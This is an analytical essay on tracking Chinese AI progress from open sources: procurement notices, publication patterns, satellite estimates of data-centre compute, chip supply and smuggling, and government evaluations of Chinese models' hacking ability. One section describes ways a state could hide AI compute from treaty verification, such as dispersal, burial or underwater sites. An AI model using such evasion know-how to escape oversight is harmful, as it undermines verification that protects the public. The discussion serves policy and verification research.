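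CIA analysts in 1947 had similarly failed to revise their view of Soviet uranium when they learned of huge calcium shipments from Bitterfeld. Wuhan's AI work has so far proved much less important than the Soviet bomb. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) suggested that the city's experiments with AI that learns from its surroundings might matter far more than DeepSeek. They put the capacity of Wuhan's AI Computing Center at 400 petaflops in September 2024, up from 100 when it opened. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about one petaflop of the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. If the figure is in those units, the centre was equivalent to about 400 H100s, when the American company xAI was starting up a site with 100,000. The strongest Chinese models since then have come from companies in Hangzhou and Beijing.

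CSET proposed to keep the board running with a team of 11, most of them Chinese linguists, and offered to give its methods to any suitable non-commercial body in the United States or an allied country. Nobody seems to have taken up the offer, at least in public. In December 2023 Hannas and Chang told the Senate forum that efforts to monitor Chinese science, including those of think tanks like their own, were "short-term, sporadic, and forgotten days after they are published." In May 2025 they and Daniel Chou, who had also worked on the board, wrote that the United States and its allies still had no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. They would hardly have written this if the board had been running. All three have continued to produce separate reports, including one on robots and other physical AI that CSET's *Peer Watch* dates to December 2025. An intelligence agency may have built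 something similar to the board in secret.

### What the Chinese armed forces ask to buy

Procurement notices are better evidence than most statements of ambition, because the buyer has to tell suppliers what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024.

They found these in a larger set of procurement documents by using keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which judged whether each document concerned AI. The same model translated the requests and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese text. Their definition of AI was wide enough to include data labelling and robots as well as language models. They did not count requests by type, since many were vague or covered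 several tasks, so the study can identify themes but not how common each one is relative to the others.

The army asked for AI in every area the researchers examined. It wanted software to help commanders choose targets, tools for finding ships and submarines, and programs that make or detect faked video. In one request, it sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also wanted forecasts of social unrest based on news and social media. Some requests specified advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and some specified DeepSeek's models.

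Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues infer that the army was buying experiments and prototypes and trying to attract companies that had not worked for it before. That would also explain why the notices were so frank about subjects the army normally keeps secret.

A request does not show that any company made a satisfactory bid, that the product worked, or that a unit ever used it. It may be evidence that the army lacked the capability when it wrote the notice, though the army could also have been replacing an older system. To learn more, an analyst would need later documents, such as the notice naming the winning bidder, and then some sign of the product in training or operations. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell how far the army has adopted what it asked for.

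The set is also unrepresentative, which limits its value for warning. It contains no classified requests or major weapons systems, and the army presumably gives its most important AI work to established suppliers by other means. An analyst who read only these notices would conclude that the army was trying many small projects, and might miss a major programme.

The study is useful for understanding military use, but it provides little evidence of how close Chinese developers are to the frontier. The requests for DeepSeek's models show that parts of the army wanted to use a commercial model, which testing the model could not have revealed.

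### How published evidence misleads

Counting papers is the easiest way to measure a country's research, but one of the least reliable. Wuhan University's School of Information Management, best known for library and information science, came first in CSET's ranking of AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 and second in 2020. It published 1,249 papers in 2020, ahead of Tsinghua University's entry with 1,132. China's leading AI researchers mostly publish their best work in English, at international conferences, so a count of papers in Chinese journals misses most of it. A count also gives a minor application of AI the same weight as a new training method.

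For years Chinese local governments paid subsidies for filing patents, which encouraged applications of little value. In 2021 the national patent office told them to end payments for applications by the middle of the year and to phase out the remaining subsidies by 2025. A rise in filings before then is weak evidence of a rise in invention. Patents also filed abroad, or kept in force by paying fees, are a better sign that the owner thinks the idea is worth money. Even these come late for early warning, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. A company can also keep a training method secret instead of patenting it.

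Companies and local officials also exaggerate. In 2021 Alibaba announced a model with 10 trillion parameters, or weights, compared with 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3, and called it the largest in the world. But the model used only a fraction of its parameters for any one input, and the total was a poor guide to what it could do. Tencent described a program that played computer games as a "seed" of general AI. Wuhan's high-tech industry association counted 995 AI enterprises in the city in 2023, a figure that depends on how much AI work a firm must do to qualify. Soviet scientists promoting cybernetics had similar reasons to claim they had already achieved what they only hoped to do.

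Untranslated Chinese sources can bias an assessment in a different way. Translators have usually worked on documents that someone already considered important, so people who can't read Chinese see a selection shaped by earlier expectations. Language models have made this much less of a problem. A small, cheap model translated all 9,000 tenders, which would have taken a team of linguists months. Specialists are still needed to catch mistakes in technical terms and names, and to recognise when an official phrase is routine.

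Timing is harder to correct for. AI companies often publish a paper on the day they release the model it describes, or months afterwards, and some publish nothing about their best methods. A foreign reader may therefore get a steady supply of accurate papers about work that a company finished long ago.

### When the papers stop

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then an air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. The journals contained no replies. He also noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, although about a hundred papers on the subject had appeared in the year after its discovery. Flerov concluded that the Americans were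 secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

He was right. Physicists in the United States had begun to withhold papers on fission in 1940, at first on their own initiative, and by 1942 their government was organising the Manhattan Project. The Soviet government approved a small uranium project in September 1942, but historians cannot easily separate the effect of his letter from that of a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, which spies in Britain had sent to Moscow in 1941.

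The inference worked because Flerov knew what normal publication in his field looked like, and because scientists at several competing universities, with no product to protect, had stopped publishing at the same time. But many American nuclear physicists had moved to radar research, which could also have explained the missing papers. Flerov also could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had come, and their first reactor did not start up until that December.

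Silence about research is much more common in AI, so it is weaker evidence of a breakthrough. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for up to six months. A company has good reason to hide its methods from competitors even if it has made no breakthrough, so the likelihood ratio for this kind of silence is close to one.

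A few details can help to distinguish a commercial secret from a state secret:

| | Points towards commerce | Points towards state secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops publishing | One company, or several that compete for the same customers | Companies, universities and state institutes at about the same time |
| What disappears | Details of methods, while job advertisements and product news continue | The whole subject, along with the names of people who worked on it |
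| How it ends | With a product, a price list or a patent | With no product, although spending continues |

None of these signs is conclusive. A private company may want to protect its methods while officials also forbid it to publish them. China's travel limits can remove researchers from foreign conference programmes even when nothing has changed in their laboratories. A project can also disappear simply because it ended, as the one in Xiamen did, while others at the university went on publishing about general AI.

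An observer needs a record of who used to publish on what to notice that researchers have stopped publishing. Flerov could remember this because his field was small. Chinese AI has thousands of active researchers, so somebody would have to maintain the record for years, and a series of separate reports cannot provide that continuity.

### The Chinese and American systems

China pays people to do this kind of work through a science intelligence system that dates from 1956 in Hannas and Chang's account. CSET traces the statutes behind it to 1958. The system is separate from China's secret services and consists of interlocking national, provincial and local organisations, which collect foreign publications, analyse them and answer requests from officials and researchers. It has more than a dozen professional journals and receives reports from Chinese embassies. CSET credits it with helping China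 to develop nuclear weapons.

The size of the staff is uncertain. A CSET paper from September 2020 put it at more than 60,000. Four months later CSET put it at about 100,000, this time including field operatives, which may explain the difference. Hannas and Chang trace the larger figure to a 2019 article in one of the profession's Chinese journals. They contrast this with the United States, where probably fewer than 100 people can analyse Chinese science in the original language.

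A ratio of 1,000 to one exaggerates the gap. The Chinese total covers every science and every foreign country, and includes people who serve local industry. The American number is a guess and counts only China specialists. Chinese readers also have much more to do, because they look for technology to acquire as well as for surprises. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the system works less as early warning than as a "siphon" for technology transfer, although Hannas and Chang told the Senate a year later that it lets China avoid surprises. The 2022 description fits the public evidence better. Chinese companies had read OpenAI's papers and built their own large language models, but ChatGPT's success in late 2022 still caught them unprepared, and Baidu and others hurried to produce rivals.

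The United States once had a strong open-source service, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, whose staff monitored and translated foreign media during the Cold War. Its successor is the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. Merchant (2023), in *Congress to the intel community*, cites three people familiar with the office who said it had cut its budget for several years in a row before 2022. Most of the 18 US intelligence agencies have their own open-source programmes, with no common way of analysing or sharing what they find. In 2013 a national commission found that the agencies mostly ignored foreign research outside the military field. Hannas and Chang said ten years later that this had not improved.

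American agencies use open material heavily for other subjects. CIA director John Ratcliffe told the House in 2025 that open material was the most cited kind of source in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to Safehouse Briefing's *OSINT Keeps Expanding. Washington Is Still Catching Up* (2026). The share of that material concerning foreign technology is not public.

### Proposals for an American open-source body

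In 2020 CSET proposed a National Science and Technology Analysis Center that would sit outside the intelligence agencies and be independent like the National Science Foundation. The law governing the agencies makes it difficult for them to share findings with companies and universities, or to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. An outside centre could do both. The comparison is essential for AI, because measuring how far one country lags behind another requires assessing both.

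*Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, also calls for a dedicated organisation. SCSP is less concerned with where the organisation is placed, as long as it has a voice among the intelligence agencies. It argues that ordinary analysts cannot do the work in their spare time, because collecting foreign data, buying it legally and judging its credibility are specialised jobs.

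A review of early intelligence on COVID-19 by Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee lends the idea some support. They read the classified reports from December 2019 and January 2020 and found that the most useful early warnings had come from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, with little sign that secret collection had added anything valuable. The cables were not open sources, however, and a virus that is filling hospitals is easier to see than an AI model on a company's own computers.

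Opponents told Merchant that a new agency might be unnecessary bloat and would take money from existing ones. Hannas and Chang say that congressional committees liked the idea of a centre but could not agree on who should own it. Another objection is that private organisations already do this work. Frederick Kagan, who oversees widely read daily reports on the war in Ukraine, thinks the government should learn to use this private supply "instead of trying to buy it."

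The cost objection is reasonable against a large new agency but not against a team of 11. A new body could either reduce or increase duplication. The agencies already risk paying separately for the same commercial data. A central buyer could stop that, but a body with no authority over them would just be another customer. Private supply is plentiful for a war that everyone is watching, but it has been less dependable for Chinese AI research, where CSET was the private supplier and its board apparently never got beyond a pilot.

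Carmen Medina, a retired senior CIA official, has suggested getting better evidence by having a small group of open-source analysts compete for several years against colleagues with access to secrets. If both groups made dated, numerical forecasts about Chinese AI, comparing their scores would show how much the secret material added.

In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a more modest bill that would make agencies report what they spend on open-source work and how many people do it. It would also have them study shared services and the use of AI in planning collection. Major reforms in the previous year's House bill did not make it into the final law, as Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) notes. The new bill would leave money and authority largely with the existing agencies.

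### China closes its databases

Foreign readers have lost access to some of this material. In March 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, told universities abroad that from 1 April it would suspend their access to several collections, including theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. It cited new rules on sending data out of the country. CNKI had been one of the main sources for CSET's indicator board. That spring Wind, a Chinese financial data service, also restricted what foreign subscribers could see about Chinese companies.

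Other barriers are less formal. SCSP describes websites that ask for a real name, a Chinese phone number or an official identity number, and pages that their owners have altered, moved or deleted. The tenders that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer accessible online.

Foreign research has contributed to these losses. In May 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American think-tank studies based on Chinese public data, including work by CSET, had helped to prompt the restrictions. Probasco and colleagues now leave out references to individual tenders because they are sensitive, and invite readers with questions to contact them. This may protect what remains of the source, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the quotations and translations.

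Restricted access to a database is weak evidence of any particular AI breakthrough, because the restrictions also cover census tables and company records. The greater problem is that they make it harder to tell when researchers have stopped publishing. If a Chinese researcher's name disappears from the papers a foreign analyst can see, the researcher may have joined a secret project, or the analyst may have lost access to the journal. Copies saved before the restrictions help with the years they cover, but they cannot show who has stopped publishing since.

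## Chips, power and data centres

The building, power supply and cooling that a Chinese company's chips need are harder to hide than its methods, which it can keep out of the journals. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Publicly available satellite images already show the transmission lines that serve plants with similar power needs, such as aluminium smelters.

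Analysts can also estimate how many chips exist, without knowing where any of them are, from the sales and capacity of the few companies that can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

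### From a satellite image to a training run

The research group Epoch AI has published a detailed method for estimating a data centre's computing power from pictures. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators, and a substation. In China the substation is often in its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

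Cooling capacity is a good measure of a data centre's size because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products then estimates their total capacity. At a Google building in Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Dividing cooling capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat, such as lighting, gives the power available to the computers, called IT power.

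The true cooling capacity could in theory be half or double the model's figure. Epoch finds that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. But it tuned the model on some of the sites it used to test it, so the errors may be larger with unfamiliar equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

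The next step is to estimate the number of chips from the power. A commonly published figure is that 100,000 Nvidia H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. Nvidia rates the chip alone at up to 0.7 kW, and the rest goes to other parts of the server, the network and cooling. Other sources allow different amounts for this overhead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rating by 2.5 when estimating the power needs of all AI chips, which would make 1.75 kW for an H100. A 130 MW site could therefore hold from 74,000 to 108,000 H100s.

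An analyst can estimate the computation in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, but chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If 100,000 of them averaged 35 percent of their top speed for 90 days, they would perform about 5.4 × 10^26 operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful models of that year at about 10^25 operations, so this run would be about 50 times as large.

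The errors multiply along the way:

| Step | Low | Central | High | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the site | 93 MW | 130 MW | 182 MW | Cooling estimate wrong by a factor of 1.4 |
| Number of H100s | 53,000 | 100,000 | 152,000 | 1.75, 1.3 or 1.2 kW per chip |
| Operations in 90 days | 2.0 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 10.5 × 10^26 | Chips achieve 25, 35 or 45 percent of top speed |

The low and high columns assume that every error pushes the estimate in the same direction, so the true value would usually lie well between them. But the table also assumes that the analyst knows the chips are H100s and that all of them are being used for one model.

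### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in China. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Four buildings in the other zones had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch checked this figure against estimates based on the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

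Three of the four buildings appeared to be working. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured ghosts around the fans, which appear when the blades are spinning because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Cars were parked outside one building.

Images could not show how many of the racks inside were full, so Epoch AI used a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the surrounding development zone. *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power now in use at 170 MW. Cottier and Bye also had to infer the type of chip. They took estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assumed that chips went into service four months after sale, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. The site's total was therefore equivalent to 81,000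 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data centre, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Horinger has about 7 percent of that, with a range of 3 to 13 percent if the Colossus figure is right, so the gap is large even though the exact share is uncertain. Dividing Horinger's 170 MW by 1.3 kW per H100 would give 131,000 H100s, about 60 percent more than Epoch's estimate, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

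Horinger is a useful guide to China as a whole only if no other site there is much larger. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. However, Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays an August 2026 Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. If the full gigawatt went to chips as efficient as Horinger's, the site would have the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, six times as many as Horinger. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai is using only a small part of its site so far.

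Coverage of China is thinner than coverage of the United States. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of its sites are American. An earlier dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, was thought to capture only 10 to 20 percent. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. It tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and counted over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States.

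Imagery is most useful for early warning while a site is still being built. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was working by June 2025, 20 months later. Another building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch expects it to open in February 2028. Epoch projects that Horinger will then have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s, compared with 3.7 million at the largest American site planned for that date.

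### How many chips Huawei makes

The Horinger estimate depends on an estimate of Huawei's chip sales. Published figures for Huawei's output vary widely, mainly because they count different things. A factory prints many dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, on each wafer. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, and neither is usable without high-bandwidth memory.

SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated from wafer capacity that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to them. That is an upper limit, because SMIC has other customers and the calculation leaves out memory. Epoch AI regards memory as Huawei's main constraint currently and expects the company to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled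 in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result from the number of finished chips. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 in 2025 and put their combined computing power at about 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Doubling the number of Huawei chips would raise that share only to about 10 percent. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that the company could not meet demand for its AI chips even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

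Some of these chips contain dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export restrictions. RAND put their combined computing power at about that of 1 million H100s. Cottier and Bye give sales of 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, which would have needed about 2.4 million dies. In principle, TSMC's dies could have supplied all of those chips, though some dies fail during assembly and SMIC certainly made others. Sales to date are therefore a poor guide to how many dies China can make itself, which matters more for a forecast.

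### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. RAND wrote the same year that even the highest estimates typically involved tens of thousands of chips. Court cases prove that some chips were smuggled, but they give only a minimum for the total.

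The alternative is to estimate smuggling by subtracting the chips with known owners from all those sold. *How to Catch a GPU* shows why this works badly. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller firms and unknown owners elsewhere. That second group is 24 times as large as the median estimate for smuggling in 2024, so an error of about 4% in counting it could hide all the smuggling or double the estimate.

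*Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, calls it absurd to think that smuggled chips could power so large an industry. It points to public tenders, such as one from China Telecom for an estimated 5,248 servers. Smuggled chips probably do supply only a minority of China's compute, but the trade could still be large in absolute terms. A company buying chips illegally would be unlikely to publish a tender for them, so public tenders reveal little about the size of the trade.

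Legal sales could soon matter more than smuggling, and analysts would find them easier to count. Since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful version of the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

### Finding a hidden data centre

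Huawei does not hide its Horinger site, but research on verifying a future AI treaty considers the harder case of a state trying to conceal its chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The paper predicts that as the amount of compute needed to violate a treaty falls, the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of enforcement to break down.

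Wasil and colleagues thought infrared images were especially promising, because chips produce heat that is hard to hide. But they also described ways to evade this method, such as burying the site or pumping its heat into a large body of water. A state could also evade power monitoring by putting a data centre inside a power station, where heavy equipment and high-voltage lines look normal.

Dispersal is a more serious problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000, which would train one model over fast network links. Each site would draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW, so the chips could go into existing buildings, and satellite images would show no new construction. Training would be less efficient, but a government could probably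 afford to pay, say, 30 percent more.

Small sites will also become more capable. The same paper cites estimates that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold a year. Together these would cut the electricity needed to reach a fixed level of capability almost fivefold each year. A state that wanted the world's best model would still need a great deal of power, because the best models will also keep improving, but a state that only wanted to match last year's best could hide much more easily.

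*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the most unusual way to hide a data centre. A submerged site with the power of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible and would be hard to find once built. Construction could be easier to detect, because the builders would need pressure vessels from one of a few manufacturers and cable-laying ships whose positions are public. An underground site disguised as a mine would be easier to maintain. An ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to set up than either, because deliveries and staff would not attract attention.

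For these reasons *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats imagery, suppliers' records and open sources only as supplements to stronger methods, such as monitoring devices attached to chips. These sources still have some value, because concealment is expensive and involves specialist contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, and Scher and colleagues expect even secret government projects to have bought theirs through traceable channels at some point. The record on China is less encouraging, because TSMC's own books listed the orders for Huawei's 3 million dies under another company's name. As SMIC and Chinese memory makers expand, more of the supply will also come from factories whose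 records foreigners cannot inspect.

### What the buildings cannot show

Even a perfect count of the chips in China would leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that China now has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them in foreign clouds. The institute expects the rented share to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, almost a third of the projected total. Satellite images do not reveal who a data centre's customers are, whether it is in the United States or elsewhere. Epoch lists SpaceX's AI business, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2 in the United States, so the 7 percent figure, which compares two buildings, does not show how two developers compare.

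It is also hard to tell how much compute goes into training new models and how much into serving users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the compute used for serving from the amount of text that customers process. It estimates that serving Chinese business customers takes about 50,000 H100s, or 21 percent of the compute that serves users, which implies a total of about 240,000. But the main evidence for the business figure is an OpenAI report on its own customers, so the result depends on how closely Chinese companies resemble American ones. Measurements of a site's power draw might help to separate training from serving, but they are too coarse to show what kind of model is being trained.

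A busy data centre does not prove that a training run succeeded. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. The failed attempt would have produced the same spinning fans and rising vapour as a successful one.

Compute is an imperfect guide to capability for another reason. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, but that the best Chinese models trail by only about 6.5 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Algorithms are also improving threefold a year, so a country using the same methods with one-sixteenth of the compute should trail by about 13 months. On these rough figures,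 China's lag is about half as long as the gap in compute would suggest. The institute attributes much of this to distillation, and efficient design, for which DeepSeek is known, may have contributed. China may also have more compute than outsiders have counted.

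## Tests of released models and signs of distillation

Once a Chinese company releases a model, foreigners can test its abilities instead of inferring them from buildings and chip sales. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which a foreign laboratory can test on its own computers without asking the developer or showing it the questions. The laboratory can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model, or retrain the model not to refuse dangerous requests. If a model is available only as an online service, the developer can read the testers' questions, close their accounts or change the model between tests.

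The weights also help outsiders estimate how much computation went into a model. A common rule is to count six operations per active parameter for each token of training text (a token is a word or part of one). Epoch AI lists 22 billion active parameters for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and Alibaba says it trained the model on 36 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which matches Epoch's estimate. Anyone can check the parameter count in the released files, but the token count comes only from Alibaba. Epoch rates this estimate "likely", but it rates its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, whose weights are secret, "speculative".

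The largest models are expensive to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the size of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, as about 1.56 terabytes, and the software foundation Mozilla lists 64 or more chips for running it. Many independent researchers cannot afford that many chips, though a government laboratory can.

### The American government's evaluations

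The US AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to test Chinese frontier models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first of these evaluations in September 2025. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks).

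The gap varied greatly with the task. In a table that CAISI published that December, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 90 percent for the best American model. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, V3.1 scored 40 percent, compared with about 74 percent for GPT-5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" fits the Cybench result but not the academic one.

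CAISI also said that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less to use. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out that CAISI had compared V3.1 only with GPT-5-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model. The comparison may be sound for those two models, but it cannot support NIST's general statement that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. By May 2026 CAISI was reporting that a newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

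The December table came from an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 93 percent to GPT-5's 92 on one mathematics test, but was well behind on hacking and software.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it lagged leading American models by about eight months overall. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI gave weight to tests with non-public questions, including PortBench, its own test of rewriting programs in another language. V4 scored 44 percent on PortBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent.

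One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned V4 to the public tests or trained it on material containing the answers. However, CAISI estimated a large gap on a public set of hacking problems too, 32 percent against 71. Difficulty probably accounts for part of the pattern, since two models that score above 90 percent have little room to differ. Outsiders cannot check the PortBench results because CAISI keeps the questions private.

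To combine tests of different difficulty, CAISI uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θ_i and each task *j* a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j))). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On tasks that V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore have a 93 percent chance.

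CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, which Z.ai released in June, about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 and equal in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026. These results imply a lag of six months overall and four months in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model between two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, no better than V4 and about half the score of Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access.

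In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot had published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. One test simulated an attack on a company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 also attempted 41 exercises in exploiting flaws in Chrome's code but never managed to run commands of its choice on the target. The best models did so in about 20.

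CAISI's latest published estimate concerns GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST called it the best open-weight model yet for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Company tests gave mixed results. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

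### How to compute a capability lag

To compute a lag, an analyst takes the follower's score, finds the first model from the leading country that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. These figures from Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allow a small example:

| Model | Country | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 25 March 2025 | 144.0 |
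| o3 | United States | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 |
| Grok 4 | United States | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | China | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 |

Of the American models in the table, o3 was the first to reach Qwen's score. It came out 100 days before Qwen, so the lag was 3.3 months.

Small choices can change this answer. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and counting from that date would make the lag just over seven months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for the Qwen model is 141.9 to 148.4, and if its true score were 147, Grok 4 would be the first match and the lag would be 16 days. The lag for a single model can therefore be wrong by months even if every test was fair, which is a reason to prefer averages over many models.

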